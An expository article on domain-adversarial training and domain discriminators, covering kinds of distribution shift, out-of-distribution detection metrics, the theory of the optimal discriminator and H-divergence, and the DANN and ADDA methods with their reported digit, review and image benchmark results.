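# Domain discriminators for adapting classifiers under distribution shift and detecting out-of-distribution inputs

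## Adapting a classifier when the data change

Domain adaptation is a branch of machine learning that deals with classifiers used on data that differ from their training data. A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, and its accuracy on held-out examples reliably predicts its accuracy in use only if later inputs come from the same distribution. Often they do not, as when a hospital buys a different scanner, or a company trains on synthetic images because real ones cost too much to label. Wilson and Cook (2018) report in *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* that annotating a single street photograph in the Cityscapes dataset took about an hour and a half. Unlabelled photographs are cheaper to obtain, and domain adaptation tries to use them.

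MNIST, a collection of scanned handwritten digits on plain backgrounds, is a convenient example. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and a network trained on it classifies more than 99% of unseen digits correctly. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) made a coloured version, MNIST-M, by blending each digit with a random patch of a colour photograph. Each pixel's new value in each colour channel is the absolute difference between the digit and the photograph, so the patch appears inverted wherever there is a stroke. People can read these digits with little extra effort, but the network trained on plain MNIST gets only 52% of them right, compared with 96% for a network trained on MNIST-M with labels. SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs, differs even more from MNIST. The MNIST network gets about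 25% of SVHN right, while random guessing among ten digits would get about 10%.

In this example, MNIST is the *source domain*, the distribution that supplies labelled training data. MNIST-M or SVHN is the *target domain*, the distribution the classifier must work on, which supplies only unlabelled images for training. Unsupervised domain adaptation is the task of using labelled source images and unlabelled target images to find a classifier h with the lowest possible target error, which is the probability that h(x) ≠ y for a target image x with true label y. "Unsupervised" refers only to the lack of target labels. Both domains have the same ten classes, the digits 0 to 9.

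Ganin and colleagues' domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) raised accuracy on MNIST-M from 52% to 77% without using any target labels, but it did not improve accuracy when adapting from MNIST to SVHN.

### Three kinds of shift

Here p_S and p_T denote probabilities in the source and the target, x is an image, and y is its label. Researchers classify differences between the source and the target by which part of the joint distribution of x and y changes.

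In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the relationship between input and label does not, so p_S(x) ≠ p_T(x) while p_S(y|x) = p_T(y|x). Recolouring MNIST is an example, because a 4 on a patch of foliage is still labelled 4.

*Label shift* is a change in the proportions of the classes while the distribution of images within each class stays the same: p_S(y) ≠ p_T(y), but p_S(x|y) = p_T(x|y). *ELSA* (2023) gives the example of diagnosis, where the share of infected people can change while the infection still produces the same symptoms. For digits, suppose the same writers and the same scanner produce a new batch of forms on which 1s are three times as common as 7s, and that 1s and 7s are equally likely to produce a certain smudged stroke. Leaving the other digits aside, the stroke was a 1 with probability one half when the two digits were equally common, and is a 1 with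 probability three quarters in the new batch. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) warns against treating label shift as covariate shift with inputs and labels swapped, because we can observe the new distribution of inputs directly but not the new class proportions.

In the third case, *conditional shift*, the inputs belonging to each class change but the class proportions do not, so p_S(y) = p_T(y) but p_S(x|y) ≠ p_T(x|y). For example, people in the target country might write 1 with a long upstroke, so that it looks like a 7 from the source country, and cross their 7s with a bar. A classifier trained on the source data will read the target 1s as 7s, and the unlabelled images will not reveal the error. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) calls this case ill-posed in general, because labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs together do not determine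 p_T(x|y). Further assumptions can make the problem solvable, for instance that the inputs in each class have only been shifted and rescaled. Conditional shift and label shift can also occur together.

These categories overlap. The distribution of inputs is a sum over classes,

p(x) = Σ_y p(y) p(x|y),

so if p(x) changes, then either the class proportions or the images within some class must have changed too, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out. MNIST-M inherits its labels from MNIST, digit by digit, so the class proportions can stay as they were and the change lies in p(x|y). The coloured digits are therefore an example of covariate shift and of conditional shift at once. What makes them a kinder problem than the foreign 1s is that no image bears one label in the source and another in the target. SVHN probably mixes all of it, since printed numerals replace handwriting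 and streets start counting at 1, which makes low digits more frequent.

### Support and overlap

The *support* of a distribution is the region of input space where it has data. Label shift changes how common each class is but leaves the support unchanged, provided no class disappears. For this reason, *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) excludes label shift and studies only changes to the inputs themselves. Recolouring images does move the support. In raw pixel space, the supports of MNIST and MNIST-M barely overlap, because the same digit gives different pixel values on a plain background than on a photographic one.

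Under covariate shift, p_S(y|x) = p_T(y|x), but this equality helps a learner only at points x where the source has data. Elsewhere, the source labels don't constrain p_T(y|x), and the classifier extrapolates. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists overlap between the two input distributions among the working assumptions of domain adaptation.

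Two domains whose supports don't overlap as pixels may still overlap as features, the vectors that a deep network computes from images and uses to classify them. If a plain 4 and a coloured 4 produce nearly the same vector, a rule learned on the first also works on the second. Ganin and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of their networks' features and found that adaptation succeeded where the two domains overlapped on the map. With SVHN as the source and MNIST as the target, the features were fairly well mixed even before adaptation, and adaptation raised accuracy on MNIST from 55% to 74%. In the reverse direction, the two sets of features lay well apart, and adaptation brought no gain. This correlation was judged by eye on a few dataset pairs, and it doesn't show whether forcing the features to overlap is enough to make the labels right.

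### Two senses of out-of-distribution

An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input is, loosely, one unlike the training data. For a digit classifier, it could be a 4 in a new style, such as one from a house number, or a letter B. The classifier should still label the 4 correctly, but it should reject the B, which belongs to none of the classes it knows. Researchers usually call the appearance of new classes *semantic shift* and the change of style *covariate shift*. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate axes, and detecting each is useful in different situations. A driving system needs to detect new classes when it encounters a bicycle but wasn't trained on any, and it needs to detect changed conditions when night falls and its accuracy on familiar objects drops.

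A detector gives each input a score and flags those beyond some threshold. Researchers use the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to judge the score without choosing a threshold. Suppose the detector should flag letters but not digits. Letters then count as positives, following the convention of the benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023). Each threshold gives a true-positive rate (the share of letters flagged) and a false-positive rate (the share of digits flagged by mistake). Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate over all thresholds gives the curve, and the area under it equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen letter as more suspicious than a randomly chosen digit. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, random scoring gives 50%, and a value below 50% means that the detector tends to score digits as more suspicious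 than letters.

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) showed that a detector's measured performance depends heavily on which inputs count as OOD. They trained a network on MNIST and used its confidence, the highest probability it gave to any digit, to detect letters from the notMNIST dataset. Against ordinary MNIST test images, the AUROC was 88.77%. It fell to 32.54% when they added 26,032 SVHN digits and 9,298 digits from USPS, another handwritten set, to the images that should count as familiar. The added digits made up more than three quarters of the familiar images in the second test, so if the network was the same in both tests, it was less confident about a letter than about an added digit in only about one comparison in six.

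In the same experiments, a score built only from the means and standard deviations of the network's first layer did almost perfectly on the easier test, separating notMNIST from MNIST with an AUROC of 99.79%. These statistics capture image style and almost nothing about shape, so a detector can do well on this test without recognizing which symbol an image shows.

Many benchmarks now follow Yang and colleagues in treating an image of a known class as in-distribution even when its style has changed. OpenOOD v1.5 gives the example of a blurry dog, which is still a dog, and *COOkeD* (2025) justifies the convention on the grounds that the classifier should be able to handle such inputs. Classifiers do not always handle them well. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested skin-lesion classifiers on photographs that also contained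 ink marks. The marks do not change the diagnosis, but accuracy fell by 20 percentage points with purple ink and by 9 with black, and they conclude that a detector should catch these images. By the same reasoning, an unadapted MNIST network should flag the coloured digits of MNIST-M, since it misclassifies nearly half of them.

Adaptation should make a classifier treat the coloured 4 as familiar, while detection should flag the letter as unfamiliar. A score that measures only resemblance to plain MNIST may well place the letter closer than the coloured 4. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that developers have to choose deliberately between the two goals. In their view, a system that moves from handwritten to typed digits should usually adapt rather than raise an alarm. They also found that training a network to be unsure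 about unfamiliar examples often made it worse at coping with mild changes of style. Tamang and colleagues call for models that both generalise to new styles and reject new classes, which is a more useful goal but harder to reach with a single score.

### The networks and their losses

Domain-adversarial methods use a network with three parts. The *feature extractor* turns an image x into a vector of features f. The *label classifier* turns f into ten probabilities, one for each digit. The *domain discriminator* takes the same f and outputs D(f), the probability that the image came from the source. After training, reading digits requires only the feature extractor and the label classifier.

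The discriminator's last layer produces an unbounded number a, and the sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

D = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)).

Training compares D with the true domain d, where d = 1 for source and d = 0 for target, by means of the *cross-entropy loss*:

L = −d log D − (1 − d) log(1 − D).

If D = 0.9 and the image came from MNIST, the loss is about 0.11. If the image came from SVHN, the loss is about 2.30. An output of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69 in either case, so a confident mistake raises the loss far more than a confident correct answer lowers it. Ganin and colleagues number the domains in the opposite order, with source as 0, so readers of their paper have to subtract each probability from 1 to match the formulas above. The label classifier's loss is likewise −log of the probability given to the correct digit. Target images have no labels, so they enter only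 the discriminator's loss.

In domain-adversarial training, the discriminator learns to lower its loss, while the feature extractor learns to raise that loss and to keep the digits apart for the label classifier. Gradient reversal, which flips the gradient's sign during training, makes the feature extractor raise the loss. The purpose of this training is *alignment*, making the distributions of source and target features similar. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) notes that alignment can hurt transfer when removing the differences between domains also distorts structure that the classifier needs. A related network, the *source-only discriminator*, is not part of this adversarial training. It learns without any target data, and its output scores how source-like an input is. The loss above is not enough to train it, because a network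 that saw only source images could minimise that loss by labelling every input "source". Training it therefore requires either artificial counter-examples or a different objective.

Machine learning uses the word "adversarial" in two ways. Wilson and Cook explain that it first described training against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly and deliberately so that a network misclassifies them. An example is an MNIST 4 with a few carefully adjusted pixels, which a network then reads as a 9. In domain-adversarial training, the word means that parts of the network are trained against each other, much as in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces synthetic images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The coloured digits of MNIST-M are hard for an MNIST classifier, but nobody chose the colours to make it fail. Occasionally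 both senses apply. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* describes a method from 2019 that generates examples to make both the label classifier and the domain discriminator fail, and leaves the features unchanged.

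## What a domain discriminator's confidence measures

The output of a domain discriminator has an exact meaning when the discriminator is ideal, that is, when it can take any value at any point and has unlimited training data, half from each domain. Let x stand for whatever the discriminator receives, an image or a feature vector, and let p_S(x) and p_T(x) be the densities of x in the source and the target. The average cross-entropy loss is then

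L(D) = −½ ∫ [p_S(x) log D(x) + p_T(x) log(1 − D(x))] dx.

### The best possible discriminator

An ideal discriminator can minimise the integral point by point. At a given x, setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives p_S(x)/D(x) = p_T(x)/(1 − D(x)), and solving for D(x) gives

D*(x) = p_S(x) / (p_S(x) + p_T(x)).

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proved this for a discriminator that separates real images from synthetic ones, and the proof carries over to any two distributions. Dividing D* by 1 − D* leaves p_S(x)/p_T(x), the *density ratio*, so the log-odds of the best discriminator are

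log [D*(x) / (1 − D*(x))] = log [p_S(x) / p_T(x)].

The last layer passes these log-odds, a, to the sigmoid. An output of 0.9 therefore means that the source density at x is nine times the target density.

Unequal sample sizes shift this result. If a share π of the training examples comes from the source, the log-odds become log [p_S(x)/p_T(x)] + log [π/(1 − π)]. With nine source images for every target image, the second term is log 9, about 2.2, and the discriminator outputs 0.9 where the two densities are equal. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (*Learning in Implicit Generative Models*, 2016) recover the density ratio by multiplying D/(1 − D) by (1 − π)/π, which is roughly the number of target examples divided by the number of source examples. Ganin and colleagues avoided the problem in their image experiments by drawing half of each training batch from each domain.

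Papers differ on which domain gets the label 1. *Continual Domain Adversarial Adaptation via Double-Head Discriminators* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2024) assigns it to the source, while *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) assigns it to the target. Ganin and colleagues also define the target as 1, but their pseudo-code for a small network trains the output to be higher on source examples, and in a toy experiment they treat an output of at least 0.5 as "source". Swapping the labels flips the sign of the log-odds but does not change the loss or the error rate.

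### An example with two normal distributions

Suppose that the discriminator receives a single number x, which follows N(−1, 1) in the source and N(1, 1) in the target. These are normal distributions with variance 1 and means −1 and 1. The log-odds are

log [p_S(x) / p_T(x)] = [(x − 1)² − (x + 1)²] / 2 = −2x,

so D*(x) = 1/(1 + e^(2x)). The output is 0.88 at the source mean, 0.5 at zero and 0.12 at the target mean. At x = −3 it rises to 0.998, although the source density there is only about a seventh of its value at −1. High confidence means that a point is much more common in the source than in the target, and the point may still be rare in both. This matters for inputs far from both domains.

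If we classify every output above 0.5 as "source", the boundary is at x = 0. A source example lies above zero with probability 0.159, and a target example lies below zero with the same probability, so the discriminator's error is about 0.159. No other rule has a lower error, because this one uses the log-odds to assign each x to the more likely domain.

### The lowest loss and the Jensen-Shannon divergence

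The error only counts how often the discriminator picks the wrong domain. The loss also depends on how confident it is, and the lowest possible loss measures how different the two distributions are. Let m(x) = ½(p_S(x) + p_T(x)) be the even mixture of the domains. The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over examples from p, and the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares each domain with the mixture:

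JSD = ½ KL(p_S‖m) + ½ KL(p_T‖m).

Since D*(x) = p_S(x)/(2m(x)), substituting D* into the loss gives

L(D*) = log 2 − JSD.

Goodfellow and colleagues write the same result as −log 4 + 2 JSD, because they add the two domains' terms instead of averaging them and maximise instead of minimising. The divergence lies between 0 and log 2 (about 0.69) (*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, 2026). In the example with two normal distributions, the lowest loss is about 0.36 and the divergence is about 0.34, roughly half its maximum.

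If p_S(x) = p_T(x) everywhere, and only then, D*(x) = 0.5 everywhere, the divergence is zero and the loss is log 2. But the average of D* over equal numbers of source and target examples is 0.5 for any two distributions, so a developer cannot judge alignment from the average output during training.

At the other extreme, the domains do not overlap. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) shows that the best discriminator then outputs 1 on every input from the first domain and 0 on every input from the second. Its loss is zero and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2, however far apart the domains are.

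### H-divergence and the proxy A-distance

Theories of domain adaptation mostly use a distance based on decisions instead of confidence. Let H be a class of classifiers that answer 1 or 0, such as all linear classifiers. Ben-David and colleagues define the *H-divergence* as

d_H(S, T) = 2 sup_{h ∈ H} |P_S(h(x) = 1) − P_T(h(x) = 1)|,

which is twice the largest difference in how often any classifier in H answers 1 on the two domains. It ranges from 0 to 2. Some papers drop the factor of 2, among them Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. In the example with two normal distributions, let H contain every rule that cuts the line at one point. The best cut is at zero, with 84.1% of the source and 15.9% of the target below it, and the H-divergence is about 1.37.

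The choice of H determines which differences between domains affect the H-divergence. Zhao and colleagues point out that if H contains only the two constant functions, the distance between any two domains is zero. If H contains every measurable function, the H-divergence becomes the L1 distance, which reflects every difference. Ben-David and colleagues reject the L1 distance because it cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and because it includes differences that are irrelevant to the mistakes classifiers in H can make.

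The *empirical H-divergence* replaces the probabilities with shares of two samples. If H contains the opposite of each of its classifiers, then

d̂_H = 2 (1 − min_{h ∈ H} [share of source examples with h = 0 + share of target examples with h = 1]).

With 1 standing for the source, the bracket adds the error rates on the two domains, so for equal samples it is twice the average error. Finding the exact minimum is computationally intractable for most useful classes. Researchers therefore train an ordinary classifier to tell the domains apart, measure its error ε on examples held out from training, and calculate the *proxy A-distance*:

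d̂_A = 2(1 − 2ε).

An error of one half gives 0, and perfect separation gives 2. In the example, an error of 0.1587 gives 1.37 again, because the best discriminator is a single cut.

### What changes with a real network

A discriminator of limited capacity can miss differences between the source and target distributions. Suppose the source follows N(0, 1) and the target follows N(0, 4), which has the same mean but twice the standard deviation. If the discriminator's log-odds must be linear in x, its best output is 0.5 everywhere, because the means are equal. If it can also use x², it can learn the true log-odds of source, log 2 − 3x²/8, and output 0.67 at x = 0 and 0.005 at x = 4. So when a real network outputs 0.5 everywhere, either the distributions match or the network cannot represent their difference.

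Overfitting can make two domains look more different than they are. A linear classifier on 5,000 features can usually separate 4,000 examples perfectly even if their domain labels are assigned at random. The empirical H-divergence is then 2, even though the domains don't differ. Goodfellow and colleagues gave overfitting as one reason for not training their discriminator to completion at each step. The proxy A-distance is less vulnerable because it uses held-out error, which will be near one half for a classifier that has only memorised its training examples.

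Overfitting also makes the outputs *miscalibrated*. In a calibrated discriminator, 90% of the examples that receive an output of 0.9 come from the source. An overfitted network tends to give outputs too close to 0 or 1, which distorts any density ratio calculated from them. The proxy A-distance depends only on which side of 0.5 an output falls, so exaggerated confidence does not change it.

The size of the samples limits what even a perfectly trained classifier can reveal. Ben-David and colleagues give a bound that uses the *VC dimension* d of the class H, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For samples of m examples from each domain, with probability at least 1 − δ,

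d_H(S, T) ≤ d̂_H + 4 √[(d log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m].

For single cuts on a line, d = 2. With δ = 0.05 and 2,000 examples from each domain, the true distance can exceed the measured one by at most 0.40. With 20 examples from each, this margin is 2.98, which is useless because the distance cannot exceed 2. Linear classifiers on 5,000 features have d = 5,001 and would need about eight million examples from each domain for a margin of 0.40. The bound covers the worst possible distributions, and typical errors are probably much smaller, but it shows why richer discriminators need more data.

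The smaller sample contributes most of the uncertainty. Shen and colleagues consider a system that has kept only a few source images by the time it encounters target data. Their version of the bound has a separate term for each domain, so adding target images cannot make up for having too few source images.

### Confidence when the domains barely overlap

A discriminator can classify almost every example correctly and still estimate the density ratio badly. Take N(−4, 1) as the source and N(4, 1) as the target, for which the true log-odds are −8x. With 10,000 examples from each, there is a better than even chance that no example falls on the wrong side of zero. If none does, the training loss keeps falling as the discriminator's slope gets steeper, so no finite slope minimises it. Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021), in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, analysed this problem for means at −m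 and m, and found that the number of samples needed to avoid it grows exponentially with m².

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this failure the *density chasm*. In their experiments it appeared whenever the KL divergence between the two distributions exceeded about 20 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). For normal distributions with unit variance, the divergence is 2 nats when the means are −1 and 1, and 32 when they are −4 and 4. For image data it can easily reach hundreds. More data helped little in a one-dimensional test, where the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

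To remedy this, Rhodes and colleagues build intermediate datasets by mixing examples from the two distributions in changing proportions, estimate the ratio between each neighbouring pair, and multiply the results. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues that each of these classifiers must score points unlike its training data, and proposes a single multi-class classifier instead. Rhodes and colleagues had also noticed this mismatch, but saw no harm from it in their experiments. Estimating the ratio between distant normal distributions remains a standard test, and *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) uses it to compare methods.

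For domains as different as MNIST and SVHN, a discriminator output of 0.999 is good evidence about which dataset an image came from, but poor evidence that the density ratio is 999.

### Domain distance and accuracy on Amazon reviews

Ganin and colleagues measured the proxy A-distance on Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. The task was to predict whether a review gave more than three stars, with one product type as the source and another as the target. Each of the twelve pairings had 2,000 labelled source reviews and 2,000 unlabelled target reviews, and each review was a vector of 5,000 features based on single words and word pairs. To measure the distance, they trained linear classifiers on half of the combined source and target examples and used the lowest error on the other half.

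DANN's features had a lower distance than both the raw reviews and the features of a standard network with the same number of hidden units. Averaged over the twelve pairings, DANN's target accuracy was only slightly higher than the standard network's, at 76.3% compared with 76.1%. DANN did better on nine pairings, worse on two and equally well on one.

Features from a method called mSDA improved accuracy much more, even though the proxy A-distance was higher than on the raw reviews. *Marginalized Denoising Autoencoders for Domain Adaptation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2012) introduced the method, which learns to reconstruct reviews after some of their features have been randomly deleted. The phrase "energy efficient" may never occur in book reviews, but in kitchen reviews it appears alongside words such as "good" and "love". Reconstruction links the phrase to those words, so a classifier trained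 on book reviews can use it. With mSDA features, the standard network's average accuracy rose from 76.1% to 80.3%. Chen and colleagues had already observed the increase in distance, and suggested that the new features make both the sentiment and the product type easier to recognise.

The linear classifiers did better on the mSDA vectors because mSDA put existing differences between the domains into a form they could use. It cannot have added information about the domain. Choi and colleagues prove that an invertible change of representation leaves the density ratio unchanged. The mSDA vectors include the original features, so by the same reasoning an ideal discriminator would do equally well with either representation.

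Running DANN on top of mSDA again reduced the distance substantially and raised average accuracy by one more point, to 81.3%. Reducing the distance can therefore help when the starting features stay the same, but choosing between different kinds of features by their distances would have favoured the less accurate ones here. Ben-David and colleagues' bound on target error allows for this because it also includes the lowest combined source and target error that any classifier in the class can reach. That error depends on target labels, which a domain discriminator never receives.

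## Training features to confuse the discriminator

A network trained only on MNIST can use any feature that separates the digits, including features that work only on plain backgrounds. Domain-adversarial training discourages the latter with a penalty that grows as a discriminator gets better at telling source features from target features. DANN, the original method, trains the feature extractor, the label classifier and the discriminator together.

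### The objective and its saddle point

Let θ_f, θ_y and θ_d stand for the weights of the feature extractor, the label classifier and the discriminator. L_y is the label classifier's average loss on source images. L_d is the discriminator's average loss on source images plus its average loss on target images. Ganin and colleagues combine them in the objective

E(θ_f, θ_y, θ_d) = L_y(θ_f, θ_y) − λ L_d(θ_f, θ_d),

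where λ sets the strength of the adversarial term. They look for a *saddle point* of E. At such a point, the feature extractor and label classifier minimise E for the given discriminator, while the discriminator maximises E for the given features. Since L_d enters with a minus sign, maximising E over θ_d means minimising the discriminator's loss. The discriminator therefore learns as any classifier does, and only the feature extractor works against it.

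If the discriminator were always optimal, L_d would equal 2 log 2 − 2 JSD, where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the source and target features. The feature extractor would then minimise L_y + 2λ JSD, up to a constant. A real discriminator penalises only the differences it can represent and has already learned. For the bound on target error that motivates DANN to apply, according to Ganin and colleagues, the discriminator should also be able to represent every function available to the label classifier.

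### Three updates and a reversed gradient

Each training step computes both losses on a batch of source and target images and then changes all three sets of weights, with learning rate μ:

θ_f ← θ_f − μ (∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_f)

θ_y ← θ_y − μ ∂L_y/∂θ_y

θ_d ← θ_d − μλ ∂L_d/∂θ_d.

The second and third lines are ordinary gradient descent. In the first line, the minus sign before λ makes the feature extractor increase the discriminator's loss. With a plus sign, the features of the two domains would become easier to tell apart.

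Standard software cannot run the first line directly, because it expects every weight to move so as to lower the same loss. The *gradient reversal layer* solves this. It sits between the feature extractor and the discriminator and has no weights of its own. On the forward pass it leaves the features unchanged, and on the backward pass it flips the sign of the gradient:

R(f) = f, dR/df = −I,

where I is the identity matrix. No real function has both properties, so Ganin and colleagues call R a pseudo-function. With the layer in place, ordinary gradient descent on the sum of the label loss and the discriminator loss carries out all three updates in one backward pass.

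*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014), which introduced the method, multiplies the gradient by −λ inside the reversal layer. This means λ affects only the feature extractor, and the discriminator learns at full speed even when λ is small. The later paper's image experiments do the same, but its formula for the combined loss has a minus sign before the discriminator's term in addition to the reversal layer. Taken literally, this formula would make the discriminator raise its own loss and the feature extractor lower it. The 2014 formula correctly uses a plus sign.

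### Saturation of the discriminator

A one-dimensional feature f is enough to show what the reversed gradient does. Suppose the discriminator's log-odds are a = 1.5f + b, so that a larger f looks more like the source. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a is D − d, where d is 1 for source and 0 for target. For a source feature with D = 0.8, the gradient with respect to f is

(0.8 − 1) × 1.5 = −0.3.

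Ordinary descent would increase f and make the feature look more like the source. Reversal changes the gradient from −0.3 to +0.3, so descent decreases f and moves the feature towards the target side. The step changes f indirectly, by updating the weights θ_f. Reversal also moves target features towards the source side.

At D = 0.999, the gradient is −0.001 × 1.5 = −0.0015, which is 200 times smaller. At D = 0.2, where the discriminator already misclassifies the source feature as target, the gradient is −1.2. Gradient reversal therefore produces the largest gradients for features that already confuse the discriminator, and tiny ones for the features that most need to change.

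This failure, called *saturation*, is most likely when the shift is large. For source features from N(−1, 1) and target features from N(1, 1), the best discriminator has a slope of −2, and the gradient for a source feature at the mean is about 0.24. For N(−4, 1) and N(4, 1), the slope is −8, but D at the source mean is within about 10⁻¹⁴ of 1, and the gradient is about 10⁻¹³. The gradient is smaller despite the steeper slope because 1 − D shrinks exponentially as the log-odds grow.

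A weak or half-trained discriminator saturates less, which may explain why DANN works at all on fairly distant domains. Tzeng et al. (2017) observe in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* that the discriminator tends to converge quickly early in training, when the feature extractor has the most to learn from it.

### Choosing the settings without target labels

At the start of training the discriminator's gradient is mostly noise, and a strong adversarial term would disturb the features before they can separate the digits. In their image experiments, Ganin and colleagues therefore raise λ gradually:

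λ_p = 2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1,

where p is the share of training completed. The weight is 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of training, 0.76 after a fifth and 0.99 at the halfway point. They kept this schedule for all their image datasets without tuning it. The learning rate falls meanwhile from 0.01 to about 0.0017, on a schedule they tuned for convergence and low source error.

Other settings must be chosen, but the usual method of comparing accuracy on held-out labelled examples is unavailable for the target. For the Amazon reviews, Ganin and colleagues used *reverse validation*, a variant of an earlier cross-validation method. They set aside a tenth of the examples from each domain, trained DANN on the rest, and used the resulting classifier to pseudo-label the target training examples. They then trained a second classifier in the opposite direction, with the pseudo-labelled target examples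 as its source and the source examples, without their labels, as its target. They tested this reverse classifier on the held-out source examples, whose true labels they knew. They repeated the procedure for each combination of settings and kept the combination whose reverse classifier had the lowest error.

Wrong pseudo-labels should raise the reverse error, because the reverse classifier is trained on them and tested against the true source labels. But some errors cancel out. Suppose alignment has matched target 1s with source 7s and target 7s with source 1s. The target 1s then get the pseudo-label 7. If the reverse classifier matches the digits in the same wrong way, it labels the source 7s correctly, and the reverse error is low even though every target 1 and 7 has the wrong label.

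Reverse validation also takes a lot of computation, since each combination of settings requires training two classifiers. The review experiments tried nine values of λ between 0.01 and 1 and two hidden-layer sizes, which required 36 training runs for each pair of product types. For the image networks, Ganin and colleagues judged that a search over settings would take too much computation and used the fixed schedules instead.

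### DANN's original results

Ganin and colleagues used a toy problem to show the effect on the features. The source data were two interlocking half-moons of 150 points each, one per class, and the target was a second sample generated the same way and rotated by 35°. A standard network separated the source classes but misclassified part of the target, while DANN classified both samples correctly. Many of the standard network's hidden units responded to the rotation, and the two most common patterns among those units were absent from DANN's hidden layer.

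The table gives accuracy in percent for the main image experiments. The last column shows how much of the accuracy gap DANN closed between training on source labels and training on target labels.

| Source and target | Source labels only | DANN | Target labels | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 52.3 | 76.7 | 96.0 | 56% |
| Synthetic numbers to SVHN | 86.7 | 91.1 | 92.2 | 80% |
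| SVHN to MNIST | 54.9 | 73.9 | 99.4 | 43% |
| Synthetic signs to GTSRB | 79.0 | 88.7 | 99.8 | 46% |

(The paper gives 52.9% for the gap in the first row, which does not match the accuracies beside it.)

These were strong results in 2015. Subspace alignment, an older method that matches the main directions of variation in the two sets of features, reached 56.9% on MNIST-M and slightly reduced accuracy on SVHN when the source was synthetic numbers. However, the synthetic numbers were a favourable source. Ganin and colleagues rendered about 500,000 of them from Windows fonts and adjusted the range of positions, colours and blur by hand to resemble SVHN, so the network was already 86.7% accurate before adaptation. When the source was MNIST, DANN failed to improve accuracy on SVHN. The traffic-sign task, with 43 classes and 100,000 synthetic training images, left more room for improvement.

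They also tested DANN on Office-31, a set of photographs of 31 kinds of office objects from three sources: Amazon's website, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. Accuracy from Amazon to webcam rose from 64.2% to 73.0%. Between the webcam and the SLR, the source-only network was already above 96% in both directions, which left little room for improvement. In all three Office experiments, target accuracy fell slightly late in training while source accuracy was still rising, so a developer without target labels could not tell when the decline began. Switching off the discriminator made the decline much more pronounced, which suggests that the adversarial term also reduces overfitting to the source.

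### Flipped labels and a separate target encoder

One remedy for saturation, borrowed from generative adversarial networks, is to swap the domain labels. The feature extractor can then lower the discriminator's loss on the swapped labels instead of raising its loss on the true ones. For target images, this *flipped-label loss* is −log D, and it pushes features towards the source side most strongly when the discriminator is most certain that they come from the target. With the same discriminator weight of 1.5, a target feature with D = 0.001 gets a push of about 1.50, compared with 0.0015 under gradient reversal. At D = 0.5, both methods give 0.75.

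Ganin and colleagues thought that this technique would carry over directly to DANN. Tzeng and colleagues disagree for networks in which both sets of features move. Once the features have swapped sides, the discriminator can reverse its answers, and the two networks may go on chasing each other. Their method, *adversarial discriminative domain adaptation* (ADDA), avoids this by moving only the target features. It has three stages:

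1. Train a feature extractor, which they call the source encoder, and a label classifier on labelled source images, then freeze both.
2. Copy the source encoder to make a target encoder. Train this copy with the flipped-label loss while a discriminator learns to separate its features from the frozen source features.
3. Classify target images with the target encoder followed by the original label classifier.

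Separate encoders can each specialise in one kind of image, whereas DANN's single extractor has to handle both. However, the target encoder never receives a label, so nothing in the second stage ties target features to the right classes. Tzeng and colleagues warn that this encoder may quickly learn a degenerate solution, and they rely on the weights copied from the source encoder to prevent this. *An In-Depth Analysis of Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation for Digit Classification* (2024) follows the same scheme, and *Domain adaptation in application to gravitational lens finding* (2024) describes its use on astronomical images.

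Tzeng and colleagues compared ADDA with several alternatives on MNIST, SVHN and USPS, which, like MNIST, contains handwritten digits. *Domain confusion*, an earlier method from the same group, trains the features to bring the discriminator's output to 0.5. CoGAN trains a linked pair of image generators, one for each domain. Accuracies are in percent.

| Method | MNIST to USPS | USPS to MNIST | SVHN to MNIST |
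|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 75.2 | 57.1 | 60.1 |
| Gradient reversal | 77.1 | 73.0 | 73.9 |
| Domain confusion | 79.1 | 66.5 | 68.1 |
| CoGAN | 91.2 | 89.1 | did not converge |
| ADDA | 89.4 | 90.1 | 76.0 |

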